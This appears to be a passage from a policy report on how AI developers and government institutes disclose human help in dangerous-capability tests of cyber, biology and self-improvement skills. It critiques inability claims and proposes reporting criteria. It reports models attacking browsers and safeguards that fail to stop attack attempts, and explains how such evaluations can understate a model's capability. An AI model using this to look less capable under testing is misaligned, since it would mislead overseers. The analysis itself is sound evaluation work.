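Fourteen sessions is a minimum that assumes all the experts are about equally good. If one expert in twenty knows a trick that always works, a test with 14 different experts has only about a 51% chance of including one who does. Reviewers should expect weak evidence from the novice trials. Besides the small samples already described, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* found missing control groups and methods too inconsistent to compare, including in studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

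### What developers and evaluators disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's system card for Astra gives a clear account of human help in the model's hardest cyber tests. When the company announced the results two days earlier, it left open whether the experts involved had steered the agent. The card explains that they supervised for safety and checked the results, but were "not allowed to give the model any expert knowledge or ideas". They therefore could not give the help that the card says people usually provide in this kind of work, which is to point the agent at a part of the program they know, ask it to build on their own ideas and stop it from following dead ends.

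After 29 hours, Astra broke into a browser, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public one. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. This was an intervention, but it mostly corrected a flaw in the test, because an attacker who tried the attack on an ordinary browser would have noticed the same problem. OpenAI describes "minimal human interaction besides an initial prompt" without listing the messages sent to Astra, so outsiders can't check what "minimal" covered.

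The rule against help suited this test, which measured whether Astra could do the work autonomously. Astra succeeded, so nobody can attribute its success to the experts. If it had failed, the rule would have left OpenAI without evidence of what a skilled group could do with the model.

Anthropic was less specific about Claude Mythos Preview in April. In its system card, Anthropic reports that the model could find unknown flaws autonomously "using an agentic harness with minimal human steering", but the cybersecurity chapter doesn't explain who steered the model, how often or towards what. One approval per run would be minimal steering, and so perhaps would one correction an hour. The vagueness did little harm because Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway, but it would matter if a later reviewer wanted to know whether the next model needed less steering.

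The government institutes describe their test settings more fully than what their staff did during the runs. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI gives the number of attempts and the token budget and describes the attacks as autonomous. The joint report on Kimi K3 does the same, and adds that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Neither report mentions whether staff restarted a stuck run or sent the agent a message. The word "autonomous" suggests that they didn't, but one more sentence in each report would have made this clear.

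An outside review by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the spring 2025 reports for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 against STREAM. None gave full details of the elicitation or stated concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For any one test, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria. Google's reporting may have improved since then.

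### Two inability claims about Astra

Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, but OpenAI made inability claims in two other areas, concluding that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

The Critical level in biology covers both helping an expert and doing the whole job without human intervention, but OpenAI tested for it with four prediction tasks that Astra did by itself. The table shows Astra's best score on each task, counting scores from a version that rarely refuses.

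| Task | Astra's best score | OpenAI's warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter mammal cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

All four scores are on the safe side of their warning levels, but none comes from an expert working with the model. They are therefore much better evidence of whether Astra can do the whole process alone than of whether it helps an expert. The virus-shell result is the closest to its warning level. A simple baseline scores 0.288 on that task, and Astra has covered about 77% of the distance from there to the warning level. A specialist who suggested a better method might close the remaining gap, or might add nothing.

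OpenAI calls these levels preliminary and acknowledges that three were difficult to set. It drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for those three and is working with specialists to improve the tests. It could ask some of the same people to attempt the tasks with and without Astra. Until then, a reviewer should call the claim about helping experts untested. Astra already has the safeguards for the High level, so the open question is whether it needs the stricter ones.

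The claim about self-improvement has a similar gap. OpenAI's High level concerns a model that assists its researchers, but in one of its tests, Astra worked alone. It solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was still below the warning level. This result shows how often Astra can replace a researcher on a debugging task, but not how much faster a researcher works with its help. OpenAI could measure that speedup more easily than most developers could measure misuse, because the researchers are its own staff.

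For a similar claim about Mythos Preview, Anthropic did use evidence from people working with the model. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, though their answers varied widely. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, partly because research also needs computing power. It concluded that the model was below its threshold for automating AI research, mainly because staff who used it every day didn't think it was close to replacing senior researchers. This evidence fits the claim better than a test of the model alone would, but it rests on people's impressions of their own work. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for its conclusion was hard to show to outsiders, and that it held the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

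### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 criteria that a reviewer can use to score how well a developer has described a chemical or biological test. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. For full marks on elicitation, the developer must describe the prompts, the number of answers sampled, the tools, the harness, any fine-tuning and the limits on time and tokens. No criterion covers human help during a run, so a developer could get full marks without revealing whether anyone had intervened. The checklist is meant for benchmarks, where people rarely help, and leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies.

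Some of STREAM's existing criteria could still cover assisted runs. Developers have to report whether they also tested the model under other conditions, such as with different tools, and an assisted run is one such condition. They also have to state which scores would rule out a capability and whether they set those scores before the test. If a log of the help would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen it.

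The government guidance has the same gap. The Canadian guidance sets minimum disclosures, which are the test's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance that covers only automated tests. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers elsewhere for advice on agents' harnesses. It lists expert assessments and uplift studies as separate kinds of evaluation, and an expert steering an agent fits neither very well.

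One extra criterion in STREAM's own format would fill most of the gap. For half a point, the developer would state whether anyone intervened between the starting prompt and the end of the run. For a full point, it would add the number and skill of the helpers, how many times they gave each type of help, the runs it discarded, and the agent's unaided results on the same tasks. Developers would also have to comply, and Reed and colleagues' results show that developers didn't fully meet the existing elicitation criterion.

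### Ways a report can mislead

Unrecorded help can make an agent look more independent than it was. In the first weeks after Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview, some reported that the model had made major research contributions independently. The company followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than they had seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out "a human-specified approach", and in others the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit. The staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but they hadn't kept track of their own contributions.

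For an inability claim, overstating the help is more dangerous than understating it. A developer may write that the model succeeded "only with expert guidance", which could mean that an expert found a hidden flaw or that someone typed "yes". If there is no log, the reviewer should assume the help was small and treat the success as the model's own. This rule also gives developers a reason to keep logs.

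When a model fails a test without help, the cause may be the test rather than a limit on the model's ability. In its summary of outside cyber tests, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview couldn't complete a range simulating industrial equipment, and concludes that this failure "bounded" the size of the model's improvement. The range seems to have been AISI's Cooling Tower, where the model got stuck before it reached the industrial part. Anthropic also calls these results a lower bound, which can't show that the improvement is no larger than measured.

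A developer may also present one expert's session as the most the model can do. One reason to doubt this is that Irregular thinks the flaws people find with AI outside controlled tests depend partly on "tooling, operator setup, and luck". At 95% confidence, one failed session rules out only success rates above 95%. Six failures by different experts rule out rates above about 39%, which is still nearly twice the 20% limit.

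### One report reviewed twice

Suppose a developer writes: "In ten autonomous runs of a ten-step network attack, the agent never got past step 4. A security expert then worked with it for six hours and did not reach the target file either. The model therefore gives skilled attackers no important advantage."

The claim is about experts, so the test needs expert help, and the developer included some. But the report doesn't describe the attackers, the causes of the failures or what the expert did. Even the autonomous result is weaker than it looks, since ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The reviewer should call the claim unsupported and ask for the missing evidence. The developer then reads the transcripts, repairs the command tool and recruits six professional penetration testers. Each attacks three networks alone and three with the agent.

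| Question | As first written | With the missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No important advantage to skilled attackers | Professionals gain less than 20 percentage points |
| Threat actor | "Skilled attackers" | Four professional criminals with six hours inside the network |
| Autonomous runs | 0 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 20 succeeded after the repair |
| Causes of failure | Not examined | Nine of the first ten runs stopped at the login program's invisible question |
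| Help | One expert, no log | 18 logged sessions with the agent and 18 without |
| Helpers' skill | "Security expert" | The first helper wrote security policies, and the six new ones break into networks for a living |
| Margin | Not stated | None, with 13 of 18 successes with the agent and 5 of 18 without |
| Verdict | Unsupported | The claim fails |

The professionals gained about 44 points, with a confidence interval from roughly 15 to 74. The sample is too small to show that the gain exceeds 20 points, but the developer has to show that it is below 20, and the best estimate is more than twice that. Even without the expert sessions, the 7 successes in 20 autonomous runs would have been enough to refute a claim that the model fails alone.

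The same first report could describe a model that deserves a better verdict. Suppose the transcripts show that all ten runs stopped at a well-defended second machine because the agent couldn't find its hidden flaw. The six professionals each work with the agent on four networks that have similar defences, and one of the 24 sessions succeeds. The success rate with the agent is then probably below 18%. The gain can't exceed that rate, so it is probably below 20 points too, and the developer can skip the sessions without the model. The test takes 144 hours of expert time, or three working days for each professional.

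This time the reviewer can accept the claim, but only provisionally, because the margin is about two points. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test whenever a better harness appears. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a two-point margin is too small. The reviewer should also ask who had the one success, because the claim depends on the best professionals and that tester succeeded in one of four sessions (25%). Ten more sessions with the same person would take 60 hours and show whether the success was luck.
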